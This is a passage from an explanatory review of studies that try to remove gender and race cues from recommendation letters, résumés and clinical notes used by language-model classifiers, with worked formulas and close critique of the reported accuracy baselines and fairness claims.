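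This is the opposite of the male advantage in the Singapore scores and the salary estimates. An employer who finds a proxy in a résumé therefore can't tell from that alone which group a given model will favour.

Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activity instead of the résumé text. In a separate artificial dataset, they compared average activity for Black and White applicants, and for men and women, to find one direction for race and one for gender. While a model processed a résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below one. The method also reduced the bias from college names, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer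 who rents a model through a commercial service usually can't use it.

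## Recommendation letters: deleting the top words and training again

Unlike Parasurama and Sedoc, Alexander and colleagues trained new models after deleting words, but they deleted far fewer. They used 8,992 recommendation letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Of these letters, 6,205 (69%) were about men and 2,787 were about women.

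### Neutralising the explicit terms

The letters already had placeholders instead of the applicants' names. To remove the other explicit signs of gender, the researchers combined two published lists of gendered words, which cover pronouns, titles, family terms and words like "actor" and "fraternity". They then replaced every male term with its female counterpart, such as "he" with "she" and "fraternity" with "sorority", so every letter seemed to describe a woman. They decided against neutral words such as "they" because these would have disrupted the grammar.

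Changing "men" to "women" hides which of the two words the writer chose, but not how often the writer used either one. "Women" was still a weak sign of a female applicant in the edited letters. Perhaps letters about women more often mention women's health or women's organisations.

### Sixty words from each ranking

Alexander and colleagues trained DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT), RoBERTa and Llama 2 (a language model with 7 billion parameters, now several generations old) as classifiers to predict gender from the neutralised letters. They then ranked the remaining words by average SHAP value and, separately, by term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF).

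TF-IDF doesn't need a classifier. It gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one document but occurs in few others. In its simplest form, the score of word *w* in document *d* is

TF-IDF(w, d) = frequency of w in d × log( N / n_w )

where *N* is the number of documents and *n_w* is the number that contain *w*. The researchers joined all the women's letters into one document and all the men's into another, and ranked each word by the difference between its two scores.

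With only two documents, almost every word occurs in both, so the simple formula would give it a second factor of log(2/2) = 0 and a score of zero. The published scores are not zero, so the software must have used a smoothed version, in which all shared words get the same second factor. The ranking therefore mostly compares how often a word occurs in men's and women's letters. It favours common words because it uses the difference between the scores, not their ratio. "Medical" ranks third among the male adjectives with a score only 1.6% higher in men's letters, while "humble", with a score 49% higher, misses the top ten.

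The researchers took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender from each ranking, or 60 words per ranking. The SHAP words for women included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children", and those for men included "military", "combat" and "respectful". The TF-IDF words included "research", "leadership" and "pediatric" for women, and "knowledge", "anesthesia" and "professional" for men. The women's list also included "identifier", one of the placeholders for names, so hiding the names had created a slight new cue.

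They replaced the chosen words with a mask symbol, or an unknown-word symbol for Llama 2, and retrained all three classifiers on each version of the letters.

### What the new classifiers could predict

The table gives the results on the 10% of letters held back for testing. Macro recall is the average of the share of women's letters classified correctly and the share of men's. The last two rows show scores achievable without reading the letters.

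| Classifier | Text | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Names removed only | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT | Explicit terms neutralised | 0.633 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| DistilBERT | SHAP words also masked | 0.597 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| DistilBERT | TF-IDF words also masked | 0.610 | 0.570 | 0.563 |
| RoBERTa | Explicit terms neutralised | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.553 |
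| RoBERTa | SHAP words also masked | 0.585 | 0.570 | 0.550 |
| RoBERTa | TF-IDF words also masked | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.530 |
| Llama 2 | Explicit terms neutralised | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| Llama 2 | SHAP words also masked | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| Llama 2 | TF-IDF words also masked | 0.685 | 0.497 | 0.407 |
| Always "male" | – | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| Guessing in proportion | – | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

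Neutralising the explicit terms made by far the largest difference. It lowered DistilBERT's scores from almost perfect to not much better than guessing, and masking another 60 words changed them only slightly.

Alexander and colleagues describe 63% accuracy as well above chance, but always answering "male" would be right 69% of the time. The 68% reported in their abstract is also below that baseline, so neither figure shows that the letters still reveal gender.

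Macro F1 can show whether DistilBERT does better than guessing without the text. Guessing "female" at random 31% of the time gives a macro F1 of about 0.50, and no other way of guessing without the text has a higher expected score. DistilBERT scored higher, at 0.577. Its accuracy was also higher than that of random guessing. DistilBERT labelled about 30% of the letters female and was right 63% of the time, while guessing "female" at random at the same rate would be right about 57% of the time.

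The test set has only about 900 letters, so sampling error matters. By a rough calculation, DistilBERT's macro recall of 0.573 is about four standard errors above 0.50, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But its fall to 0.560 after the SHAP masking is less than one standard error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gender can still be predicted from neutralised letters, but weak evidence that masking 60 more words made it harder to predict.

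Masking the SHAP words had even less effect on RoBERTa, whose macro F1 fell by only 0.003 and whose macro recall rose from 0.55 to 0.57. The TF-IDF list lowered RoBERTa's scores more than the SHAP list did, while the SHAP list lowered DistilBERT's more. If guessing scores 0.50, masking the SHAP words removed about a third of DistilBERT's advantage over guessing, and masking the TF-IDF words removed about a fifth. The paper's statement that performance "dropped sharply" doesn't fit either model.

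The remaining signal may also be smaller than it appears. Residency applicants usually submit several letters. In *Gender Differences in the Language of Lors*, Woo, Abramowicz and colleagues (2021) counted 1,132 letters for 316 applicants at another anaesthesiology programme. Alexander and colleagues describe a random split of letters, not of applicants, so letters about the same person may have ended up in both the training and the test data. A classifier could then associate an unusual research project with the applicant's gender in training and use that association on the test letters. Splitting the data by applicant would rule this out.

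#### Why Llama 2's score fell so far

Llama 2 shows the largest drop, from 0.561 to 0.408, which the paper lists as an improvement of 15.3 points. But the new scores are exactly those of a program that always answers "male". Accuracy equals the men's share of the letters, and macro recall is 0.50 because the program labels all the men correctly and none of the women. With the TF-IDF words masked, the scores are almost the same.

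A classifier that gives every letter the same answer can't show whether the text still reveals gender. The TF-IDF list doesn't depend on a classifier, so the same words were removed for all three models, and DistilBERT and RoBERTa could still predict gender from what was left. Llama 2 probably failed to learn the task, perhaps because of the unknown-word symbols or the training settings. AUROC might have shown whether Llama 2 still ranked women's letters differently from men's. Training it again with equal numbers of letters from each group would be another simple check.

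A low score on the retrained test can mean that the information is gone or that the training went wrong, and a developer who wants a low score has little incentive to find out which.

### One round of deletion

Alexander and colleagues call their procedure an "iterative token removal process", but they report only one round. They don't use the new classifiers to rank the remaining words and remove more.

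Further rounds could show whether macro F1 keeps falling towards 0.50, how many words that takes, and which words replace the masked ones. If "volunteer" or "mission" replaced "humanitarian", the classifier would be using the same fact about the applicant through different words. Judging by the résumé experiment, masking 60 words is unlikely to be enough.

A longer run would need controls that this one lacks, most importantly masking 60 random words of similar frequency. The researchers also built the TF-IDF list from all the letters, including those used for testing, so the list could include differences that exist only by chance in the test letters. Masking these would make the method look slightly better than it is. The positions of the masks may also reveal gender.

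Much of what distinguishes the letters may be their subject matter, which could limit what any word list can achieve. In a separate experiment, the researchers sorted the sentences into 251 topics and trained a classifier only on which topics each letter contained. It reached a macro F1 of 0.55, the same as DistilBERT after the SHAP masking. Adding the topics to DistilBERT's representation of the text gave 0.58, hardly more than DistilBERT achieved without them. An editor would have to delete whole passages to hide that a letter discusses paediatrics or military service.

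### Words that change a prediction

To measure how individual words affected the predictions, the researchers selected letters that DistilBERT had classified correctly before the 60 words were masked but that the retrained version got wrong. They masked one word at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. Because men's letters outnumbered women's, they repeated the count on random subsets and averaged the results, so some counts are not whole numbers.

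Masking "leadership" changed the prediction from male to female about 9 times and from female to male 3 times, so in these letters the word mostly supported a prediction of "male". Masking "rotation" (a period of work in one hospital department) changed 26 predictions from female to male and about 18 from male to female, so that word more often supported "female".

The two methods link four of the ten words in this part of the analysis to opposite genders. "Leadership" is on the TF-IDF list for women because it is more common in their letters, but the other method links it to men, which seems to fit the stereotype that men are leaders. "Rotation" is on the TF-IDF list for men, but the other method links it to women. The other two words are "support" and "research".

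Both results can be true. DistilBERT processes words in context, so "leadership" might push the prediction towards "male" in some sentences while being more common in women's letters overall. The counts may also be distorted, because they include only letters on which the two versions of the model disagreed. Either way, the analysis doesn't justify calling "leadership" a masculine word. This hardly matters for deletion, because the word is removed regardless, but it would matter to anyone who used the list to tell reviewers how a letter is biased.

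### Other studies of letters

*Text Mining for Bias* (Alexander, 2022), an earlier study of more than 3,000 anaesthesiology letters, also found that a classifier could predict gender better than chance without explicit gender terms. Letters for women mentioned acts of service more often, while letters for men said more about professionalism and technical skills. Some differences remained after Alexander controlled for test scores, which were equal on average for men and women.

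Woo and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, that the 1,132 letters at their programme were "relatively free of linguistic bias". They compared men's and women's letters on four features of the documents, such as length, and 19 categories of words. Only two differed. Men's letters had more tentative language and women's had more words about ability, both of which would seem to favour women. With 23 comparisons, one would expect about one significant difference by chance.

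These findings are compatible. A classifier can add up small differences across many words that counting categories may miss, as in the example of the 101 weak cues. The fact that a classifier can predict gender also doesn't show that letters for women are less favourable.

The differences also vary by field. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which men's letters had more words of outstanding praise, such as "superb", and women's had more "grindstone" words, which describe hard work. But in letters for a radiology residency, writers described women as more assertive and decisive than men. In the letters Alexander and colleagues studied, "outstanding" was more common for women. A developer who copied a word list from another field might therefore delete words that reveal little about gender in the new letters and miss the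 ones that reveal more.

#### Gendered wording without a worse assessment

*Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations* (Liu, Dubosh and colleagues, 2022) treats gendered wording and unfavourable wording as separate questions in feedback on medical students. The study used 3,162 assessments of students' work on single hospital shifts, each with a short comment and an overall rating from 0 to 3. The researchers removed names and gendered pronouns and trained BERT to predict the rating from the comment.

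If supervisors wrote less warmly about women than about equally rated men, BERT would predict ratings for women that were too low. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between its errors for women and men. But 18.4% of the comments about women mentioned families or children, compared with 8.3% of those about men, the only significant difference among 16 categories of words.

"Families" is thus a proxy for gender in these comments, and a deletion loop would probably remove it. Some of the comments praised students for how they dealt with patients' families or for working well with children. The study found no sign that women were described less favourably, but this is not strong evidence that the comments were fair. BERT predicted the exact rating only 46% of the time and human readers only 51%, so the study could have missed a small bias.

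#### When the wording itself counts against an applicant

Hiding an applicant's gender doesn't help if readers mark down the qualities that letter writers tend to ascribe to women. In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a psychology department. Writers used more communal terms for women, such as "caring" and "helpful", and more agentic adjectives for men, such as "ambitious" and "confident". The analysis controlled for publications, honours and teaching experience.

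Six psychology professors then rated letters from the same collection for hireability. The researchers had removed the names and replaced the pronouns with "he/she" and "his/her". Letters with more communal wording still tended to get lower ratings. The professors might have guessed some applicants' gender, but the wording could affect their ratings even when they didn't.

This is an argument for deleting more than pronouns, since masking "caring" might protect a woman even if a classifier could still identify her gender. But the evidence is only a correlation from real letters, and the applicants whom writers called caring may have differed in other ways.

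### The objection that deletion removes merit and identity

Alexander and colleagues have doubts about the method they test. They argue that neutralising every gender cue would also hide applicants' good qualities and important experiences, particularly those of people from marginalised backgrounds, and would treat identity as something one can switch off. They suggest that a purely technical solution may be impossible.

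They draw partly on Drage and Mackereth's *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), which examined the marketing of three companies that sell AI hiring tools. Drage and Mackereth object to treating gender and race as separate attributes that one can remove from a person's record. They see both as systems of power that also shape what employers regard as a good candidate. A company that buys a "debiased" tool may feel it has dealt with discrimination and leave its own practices unchanged. Drage and Mackereth studied the companies' claims and did not test the tools, so their argument is about what removal means rather than how well it works.

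The word lists lend some support to the part of the objection about merit. A letter without "research", "leadership", "knowledge" and "clinical" loses much of the information it was meant to convey. "Humanitarian" and "combat" may describe years of an applicant's life. Alexander and colleagues also warn that masking leaves sentences incomplete or ungrammatical, so the edited letters suit computer programs better than human readers.

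The objection is weaker for words that depend more on the writer than on the applicant. One writer could call a person "delightful" where another would say "respectful", so removing either word loses little information about the applicant. A more selective editor could remove such words and keep those that describe what the applicant has done. But many of the topics would remain, and the topics alone predicted gender about as well as the masked text did.

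### Alerting reviewers instead

Alexander and colleagues suggest using their method to tell reviewers how much gendered language a letter contains. They also suggest more diverse panels and training in implicit bias. Alexander had earlier proposed that employers screen letters and transcripts of telephone references in a similar way. Telling reviewers about the language leaves the letter intact, so the applicant keeps the credit for her humanitarian work.

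An experiment with academic economists supports the idea that reviewers need to know about differences in wording. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, asked some participants to choose a letter for a candidate and others to say which letter would most likely persuade them to interview that candidate. The letters emphasised ability, hard work or neither. The candidate's description was the same except gender, which the researchers assigned at random.

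Recruiters preferred letters about ability, especially for women. The researchers then matched letters with recruiters in simulations and split the gender gap in hiring into two parts. The first is the difference in how recruiters treat a woman and a man with the same letter. The second arises because women and men receive different letters and recruiters don't take this into account. The table shows women's advantage in percentage points, separately for recommenders who knew about recent research on gender in recruitment and those who didn't.

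| Who wrote the letters | Same letter | Different letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommenders | 3.13 | −2.01 | 1.12 |
| Informed recommenders | 3.40 | 4.23 | 7.63 |
| Uninformed recommenders | 2.79 | −7.44 | −4.65 |

If recruiters couldn't tell which applicants were women, they couldn't favour women over men with the same letter, but men's and women's letters would still differ. For the whole sample, blinding would therefore turn women's advantage of about one point into a disadvantage of about two. In a second experiment, with an online sample, the letters slightly favoured women overall, so blinding would have had a different effect.

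Neither Alexander and colleagues nor Hochleitner and colleagues tested an alert. In a blind review, an alert that a letter uses language typical of letters about women would suggest the applicant's gender, often wrongly, since 59% of the letters that DistilBERT labelled female were about men. A list of highlighted words would avoid labelling the applicant, but reviewers would need to know how to use it. The conflicting results for "leadership" show that a tool could easily give them the wrong explanation. There are also no data on how the residency programme chose among its applicants, so nobody knows whether the wording harmed women.

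Hochleitner and colleagues think addressing the letter writers would be more direct. Most recommenders chose the letter they thought would help the candidate most, but they were often wrong about which letter that was. Among the economists, 71% of those writing for a man correctly picked the letter about ability as the most effective, compared with 66% of those writing for a woman. Telling writers what recruiters respond to might reduce the difference before anyone edits a letter.

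## Clinical notes: removing gender and race from patient records

A doctor often needs to know a patient's sex because it affects which diseases are likely, whereas a recruiter can judge an application without knowing the applicant's gender. Some words that reveal gender or race in a medical record are therefore part of the diagnosis. Others reflect the habits of the doctors and nurses who wrote the notes, and a program that learns from these notes to recommend treatments can learn those habits.

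### Ranking words without a classifier

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, ranked words by comparing the notes directly, without first training a gender classifier. They listed the words in notes about women by frequency, with the most common word at rank 1, and did the same for notes about men. They then compared the two lists using rank-turbulence divergence, a measure from *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence* (2020), which also applies it to tree species, baby names and the market values of companies. The formula is

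D = (α + 1)/α × Σ | 1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α |^(1/(α + 1)), summed over all words

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are a word's ranks in the two lists. A lower *α* gives rare words more influence. Minot and colleagues set it to 1/3, so the factor in front is 4 and the outer exponent is 3/4. Each word's term in the sum is its contribution to the divergence. Here is the formula applied to five words, using the ranks that Minot and colleagues report, rounded to whole numbers.

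| Word | Rank in women's notes | Rank in men's notes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 5,545 | 246 | 0.73 |
| husband | 495 | 5,114 | 0.53 |
| flomax | 17,521 | 4,096 | 0.24 |
| coronary | 560 | 349 | 0.22 |
| grandmother | 6,090 | 7,643 | 0.06 |

The formula gives more weight to differences among common words, so "coronary" contributes almost as much as Flomax, a drug for prostate problems, even though its two ranks are much closer together. "Grandmother" contributes little because patients of both sexes have grandmothers.

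This ranking would catch "recital" in the earlier example, since "ballet" and "recital" are equally common in women's résumés and would get the same score. But it scores each word separately, so it can't detect a pattern that reveals gender only when several words occur together.

Minot and colleagues deleted the words that contributed most to the divergence from the notes, first removing enough to account for 10% of the total, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The first 10% came from only 268 words, and each later step required more words than the last because their contributions were smaller. The researchers applied every cut-off to the same ranking rather than re-ranking the remaining words after each deletion.

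### Gender and diagnoses after trimming

The main data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from 46,520 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 56% of them men. Minot and colleagues used nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries. They first removed all numbers and dates, partly because a number such as a high body weight might suggest that the patient was a man. At each trim level, they trained and tested new BERT and Clinical BERT classifiers on the trimmed notes. Clinical BERT is a version of BERT with further training on hospital notes.

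They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Write TP and TN for the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN for the numbers of wrong ones. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and guessing scores about 0. When the groups are the same size and have the same error rate, MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an MCC of 0.9 corresponds to 95% accuracy and 0.2 to 60%.

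The gender classifiers scored above 0.9 before any words were removed and about 0.2 after the first 268 were removed. The score then fell slowly, reaching roughly 0 when the removed words accounted for nearly 80% of the divergence.

The researchers also trained classifiers for the ten most common conditions in the collection.

| Condition | Women among patients | MCC before trimming |
|---|---|---|
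| Coronary atherosclerosis | 35% | 0.67 |
| Diabetes | 43% | 0.53 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 43% | 0.53 |
| Congestive heart failure | 47% | 0.51 |
| High blood lipids | 41% | 0.46 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 46% | 0.43 |
| Acid reflux | 47% | 0.43 |
| High blood pressure | 45% | 0.41 |
| Acute kidney failure | 43% | 0.29 |
| Urinary tract infection | 61% | 0.23 |

The first deletions hardly affected the condition classifiers, and most had lost only 5% to 40% of their original MCC even when the deleted words accounted for 70% of the divergence. The exception was the classifier for urinary tract infection, which lost all of its MCC. Urinary tract infection is the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients, and Minot and colleagues speculate that anatomical differences between the sexes explain the loss. But this classifier was also the weakest to begin with, so the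 loss was small in absolute terms.

#### Why most diagnoses survived

The strongest gender cues in these notes are pronouns, titles and family words, which are of little use for predicting whether someone has diabetes. Most of the ten conditions are also fairly evenly split between men and women. Words about the symptoms and treatment of these conditions therefore tend to have similar ranks in men's and women's notes, and the method removes them late.

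Medical records also contain the same information in several forms. Excluding pronouns and similar terms, "coronary" ranks 18th in its contribution to predicting gender, so the first round of removal would delete it. Yet the classifier for coronary atherosclerosis kept most of its performance, presumably because the notes also mention heart operations and drugs. This redundancy can preserve information about gender too. If a note still shows that a patient has a prostate condition after "prostate" and "flomax" are removed, it also shows that the patient is male.

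To check whether the result held more widely, Minot and colleagues trained simpler word-frequency classifiers for 123 conditions. Most performed about as well with half the divergence removed as they had before. The drop in a classifier's performance had little relation to the share of women among the patients.

#### How much of the signal was left

An MCC of 0.2 is much lower than 0.9, but a new classifier can still predict gender better than chance. The slow decline after the first cut suggests that many weak cues remained. Reducing the MCC to zero requires deleting so many words that the notes become much shorter, and four of the ten condition classifiers had already deteriorated noticeably by then.

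The remaining signal may also be larger than 0.2. The classifiers processed at most the first 512 tokens of a note, and many notes are longer. Removing the numbers beforehand also removed possible proxies that a hospital would normally keep. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can identify a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

The amount of training also matters. In a smaller experiment on about 1,300 documents from another collection, n2c2, Minot and colleagues deleted 20 hand-picked gendered words, then trained classifiers for either one or ten passes through the data.

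| Classifier | Original notes, 1 pass | 20 words deleted, 1 pass | 20 words deleted, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

After one training pass, deletion appeared to have removed gender completely, but after ten, BERT had recovered most of its original performance. With the researchers' settings, one pass through such a small collection updates the model fewer than 30 times, which is enough to learn about "she" but apparently not about subtler cues. They don't say how many passes they used in the main experiment. MIMIC-III is much larger, so even one pass would involve many more updates, but repeating the test with longer training would have made the 0.2 more convincing.

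An experiment with a language model also found that gender cues remained. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to infer the patient's sex from short case descriptions in medical exams. Masking words that state a person's sex lowered its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.74. They had not trained the model on the masked cases, and a model trained for this task might have done better. Sex may also be easier to infer from exam cases than from hospital notes, because exam writers choose details that point to a diagnosis.

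Duong and colleagues also tried replacing each of these words with its opposite, such as "he" for "she", instead of masking it. The model then gave the patient's true sex an average probability of 0.25, and this edit ranked best on a measure that rewards low confidence in the right answer. But when they told the model about the swap, the average rose to 0.77. The words still revealed the patient's sex to anyone who knew the rule, so a very low score on a test like this can be a sign that the information is still in the text.

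### Predicting race from nursing notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied race in notes from two hospitals. They had 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and about 3.6 million on 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They included only patients who described themselves as Black or White. About 10% of the MIMIC-III patients and 20% of the Columbia patients were Black.

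To redact the notes, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict race from individual words, looked through the most predictive ones, and deleted those that named a race: "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". They ignored capitalization, so "white" would also have disappeared from "white blood cells". From the Columbia notes, they also removed area codes and the names of places and hospitals that were proxies for race, such as "Harlem". This is one round of the attribute version of the loop, with a person deciding which words to delete.

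The researchers then trained new models on the redacted notes. The best model combined logistic regression with decision trees and pooled all the notes on each patient. Its AUROC was 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 on the Columbia notes. It stayed above 0.7 in every hospital unit and patient group they examined, so no single disease or ward explains the result. The AUROC was 0.81 for newborns in intensive care at the Boston hospital, who don't yet have the chronic diseases of adults.

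#### The words that identify race

The logistic regression gave high weights to words about health, skin and private life. These are some of the strongest from the two hospitals.

| Subject | Words pointing to a Black patient | Words pointing to a White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), ruddy, pale, rash |
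| Personal life | baptist, bible, members | russian, kosher, hebrew, husband |

Some of these differences are medical. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients, and "mongolian" presumably refers to Mongolian spots, a harmless birthmark more common in babies with darker skin. But Adam and colleagues see no medical reason for bruises and rashes to be less common among Black patients. Nurses may be missing them on darker skin, which rarely appears in dermatology textbooks. The notes alone can't confirm this, because they don't record what a nurse overlooked.

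Marriage rates explain part of the difference for "husband", since more of the White women in the sample were married. But among married women, the word still appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. "Family members" was more common for Black patients, at 22% compared with 14%.

The word "difficult" shows why a list of single words is hard to interpret. Nurses used "difficult stick", meaning a vein that is hard to get a needle into, for 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of White patients, and the phrase is useful to whoever draws the next blood sample. They also used "very difficult" more often for Black patients, and in some notes that phrase may be a judgement about the person. A deletion loop that works with single words would remove "difficult" from both phrases.

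Deleting more words weakened the signal but did not remove it. The AUROC on MIMIC-III fell from 0.83 to 0.76 without the common skin-related words, and to 0.73 without the 25 most predictive words for each race. At 0.73, the model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Adam and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model after the deletions. If they didn't, a model trained on the edited notes might do better.

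#### Whether physicians could tell

The researchers also showed ten redacted notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients, to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, and said about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. They correctly identified 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black patients, probably because they tended to answer "White" when unsure. Only 40% of the 43 answers given with "some idea" of the patient's race were correct.

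Adam and colleagues conclude that human experts can't recognise race in these notes as models can, so a doctor who supervises a model might not notice that it is using race. That may be true, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. They tested the physicians on ten notes: four that a model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong, and two on which it was unsure. The model would therefore have been right only about half the time on these notes too. The physicians also saw only one note per patient, whereas the best model had all of them. A fairer test would give both the same random sample of complete patient records.

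### How redacted notes can reproduce biased treatment

Adam and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on redacted notes would treat Black and White patients differently, in a simulation that combined real notes with invented treatment decisions.

1. They took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III and removed the explicit racial terms.
2. They randomly gave half the patients an imaginary condition, such as acute pain, that called for treatment. It was equally common in both groups.
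3. They assigned treatment unfairly. At a bias of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients received it and 70% of eligible Black patients did.
4. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the notes and the presence of the condition.
5. They compared its recommendations for Black and White patients in the test data, and repeated the process 100 times for each level of bias.

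When the training data had a bias of 10 points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. With a bias of 30 points, the gap was nearly 10 points. The model had no field for race, and the imaginary condition was unrelated to anything in the notes, so the gap must have come from proxies.

A simplified calculation shows why about a third of the bias came through. Let *b* be the bias in the treatment decisions, and let *q* be the probability that a patient is Black, judging by the notes. The best prediction of whether an eligible patient received treatment is then 0.8 − *bq*. The average gap between the two groups is

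gap = b × ( average q for Black patients − average q for White patients )

If the notes revealed race perfectly, the averages would be 1 and 0 and the model would reproduce the whole bias. If they revealed nothing, the averages would be equal, so the gap would be zero. Averages of 0.65 and 0.35 give a gap of 0.3*b*, which is 3 points for a bias of 10 and 9 points for a bias of 30, close to the simulated results. The model only needs to give negative weights to words that are more common in Black patients' notes, and doesn't have to calculate *q* separately.

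By the same reasoning, deleting more proxies should reduce the gap, since it brings the two averages closer together. Adam and colleagues did not run the simulation on notes without the 50 most predictive words, which would have shown how much deletion helps. The simulation also makes the notes irrelevant to the decision, so a developer could remove the bias by ignoring them. In real care, the notes contain reasons for and against treatment, and some of those reasons are correlated with race.

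### Pruning features shared by cancer site and race

In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a model's numerical representation of the text instead of deleting words. They used 3.5 million pathology reports from six American cancer registries. A neural network turned each report into 400 numbers, or features. One classifier used these features to predict which of 70 sites in the body the cancer came from, and another used them to predict the patient's race.

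The researchers listed the 50 most important features for each classifier and found 12 on both lists. They deleted these 12 and retrained the site classifier, and its accuracy fell by only 0.07%. For White, Black and Asian patients, the three largest groups, macro F1 for cancer site changed by at most 1.1 points. It changed more in two small groups, rising about 2.1 points for Native American patients and falling about 6.5 for patients recorded as "other".

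This shows that the site classifier doesn't need those 12 features. They had accounted for 40% of its total feature importance, so other features must contain much the same information. It doesn't show that the pruning removed race, because the 12 features made up only 6.5% of the race classifier's importance. After retraining, four other features appeared on both lists, and together they accounted for 6.6% of the race classifier's importance, about as much as the original 12. They may be substitutes for the deleted features, like "recital" after "ballet" is deleted.

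Shivanna and colleagues think that information about race is spread over many features. That would fit the results from the nursing notes, but their race classifier is too weak to establish it. It was right 84% of the time, and 84.2% of the reports were about White patients, so always answering "White" would have done just as well. It recognised very few patients from the smaller groups. Training on equal numbers of reports from each group would show more clearly how much information about race the reports contain.

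Shivanna and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the classifier works "without significant demographic bias influencing the outcomes". The fairness figures don't support such a broad claim. Before pruning, the average gap between racial groups in true positive rates was about 52 percentage points, and pruning changed it by less than one point. Very small groups could account for much of that gap, because a few reports can change their rates considerably. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the pruning more cautiously as a stress test of one possible route for bias.

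Removing race from one part of a model may not be enough. In a separate experiment, Liu, Qu and colleagues (*Vectors Are Not Neutral*, 2026) trained a language model to summarise hospital notes while making race hard to predict from the internal vector for the last input token. New classifiers given only that vector did little better than chance, but race remained much easier to predict from the average of the vectors for all the input tokens.

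### When a proxy is medically relevant

Whether to delete a proxy depends on why it is correlated with the attribute. "Hypothyroidism", "osteoporosis" and "prostate" all rank near the top of Minot and colleagues' list because some conditions are more common in one sex or occur only in it. Deleting "flomax" hides a drug that the patient is taking. A program that predicts atrial fibrillation may work well enough without that information, but using the same trimmed notes to check prescriptions can be dangerous.

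Other proxies depend more on who wrote the note. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* examined 13 million notes for language that casts doubt on what patients say, and found it in 0.82%. Deleting such terms, or a word like "demanding", would lose little medical information. But someone would still have to read them in context, because a patient's own account of whether they took their medicine can matter for treatment.

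Words for bruises and rashes are harder to deal with. If nurses record these symptoms less often for Black patients, the words are a proxy for race, but they also describe symptoms that need attention. Deleting the words would make the notes more alike by hiding White patients' symptoms too, and it wouldn't help a Black patient whose bruise nobody recorded. Examining darker skin better would help that patient and also weaken the proxy.

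Some researchers object to removing gender from medical data. The abstract of *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, a webinar from the medical informatics association AMIA, argues that predictive models should use gender because it is an important feature. It instead proposes giving clinical trials with more female participants more influence when training word embeddings, which improved predictions of readmission to intensive care and length of stay. The review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* similarly argues that demographic parity can stop a model from using relevant clinical characteristics and make it less accurate for every group.

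#### What can happen when a model ignores race

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared two models that predicted the risk of recurrence within three years, one with race and ethnicity as inputs and one without. They used structured records, not text, from 4,230 patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. The table shows the share of recurrences each model missed and the share of patients without a recurrence whom it flagged, at a 5% risk cut-off.

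| Group | Missed, race left out | Missed, race included | Wrongly flagged, race left out | Wrongly flagged, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. Without race, the model missed a much larger share of recurrences among Hispanic patients than among White patients. Including race narrowed the gap but led to more unnecessary tests for patients from minority groups. Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence far worse than an extra test, which favours including race.

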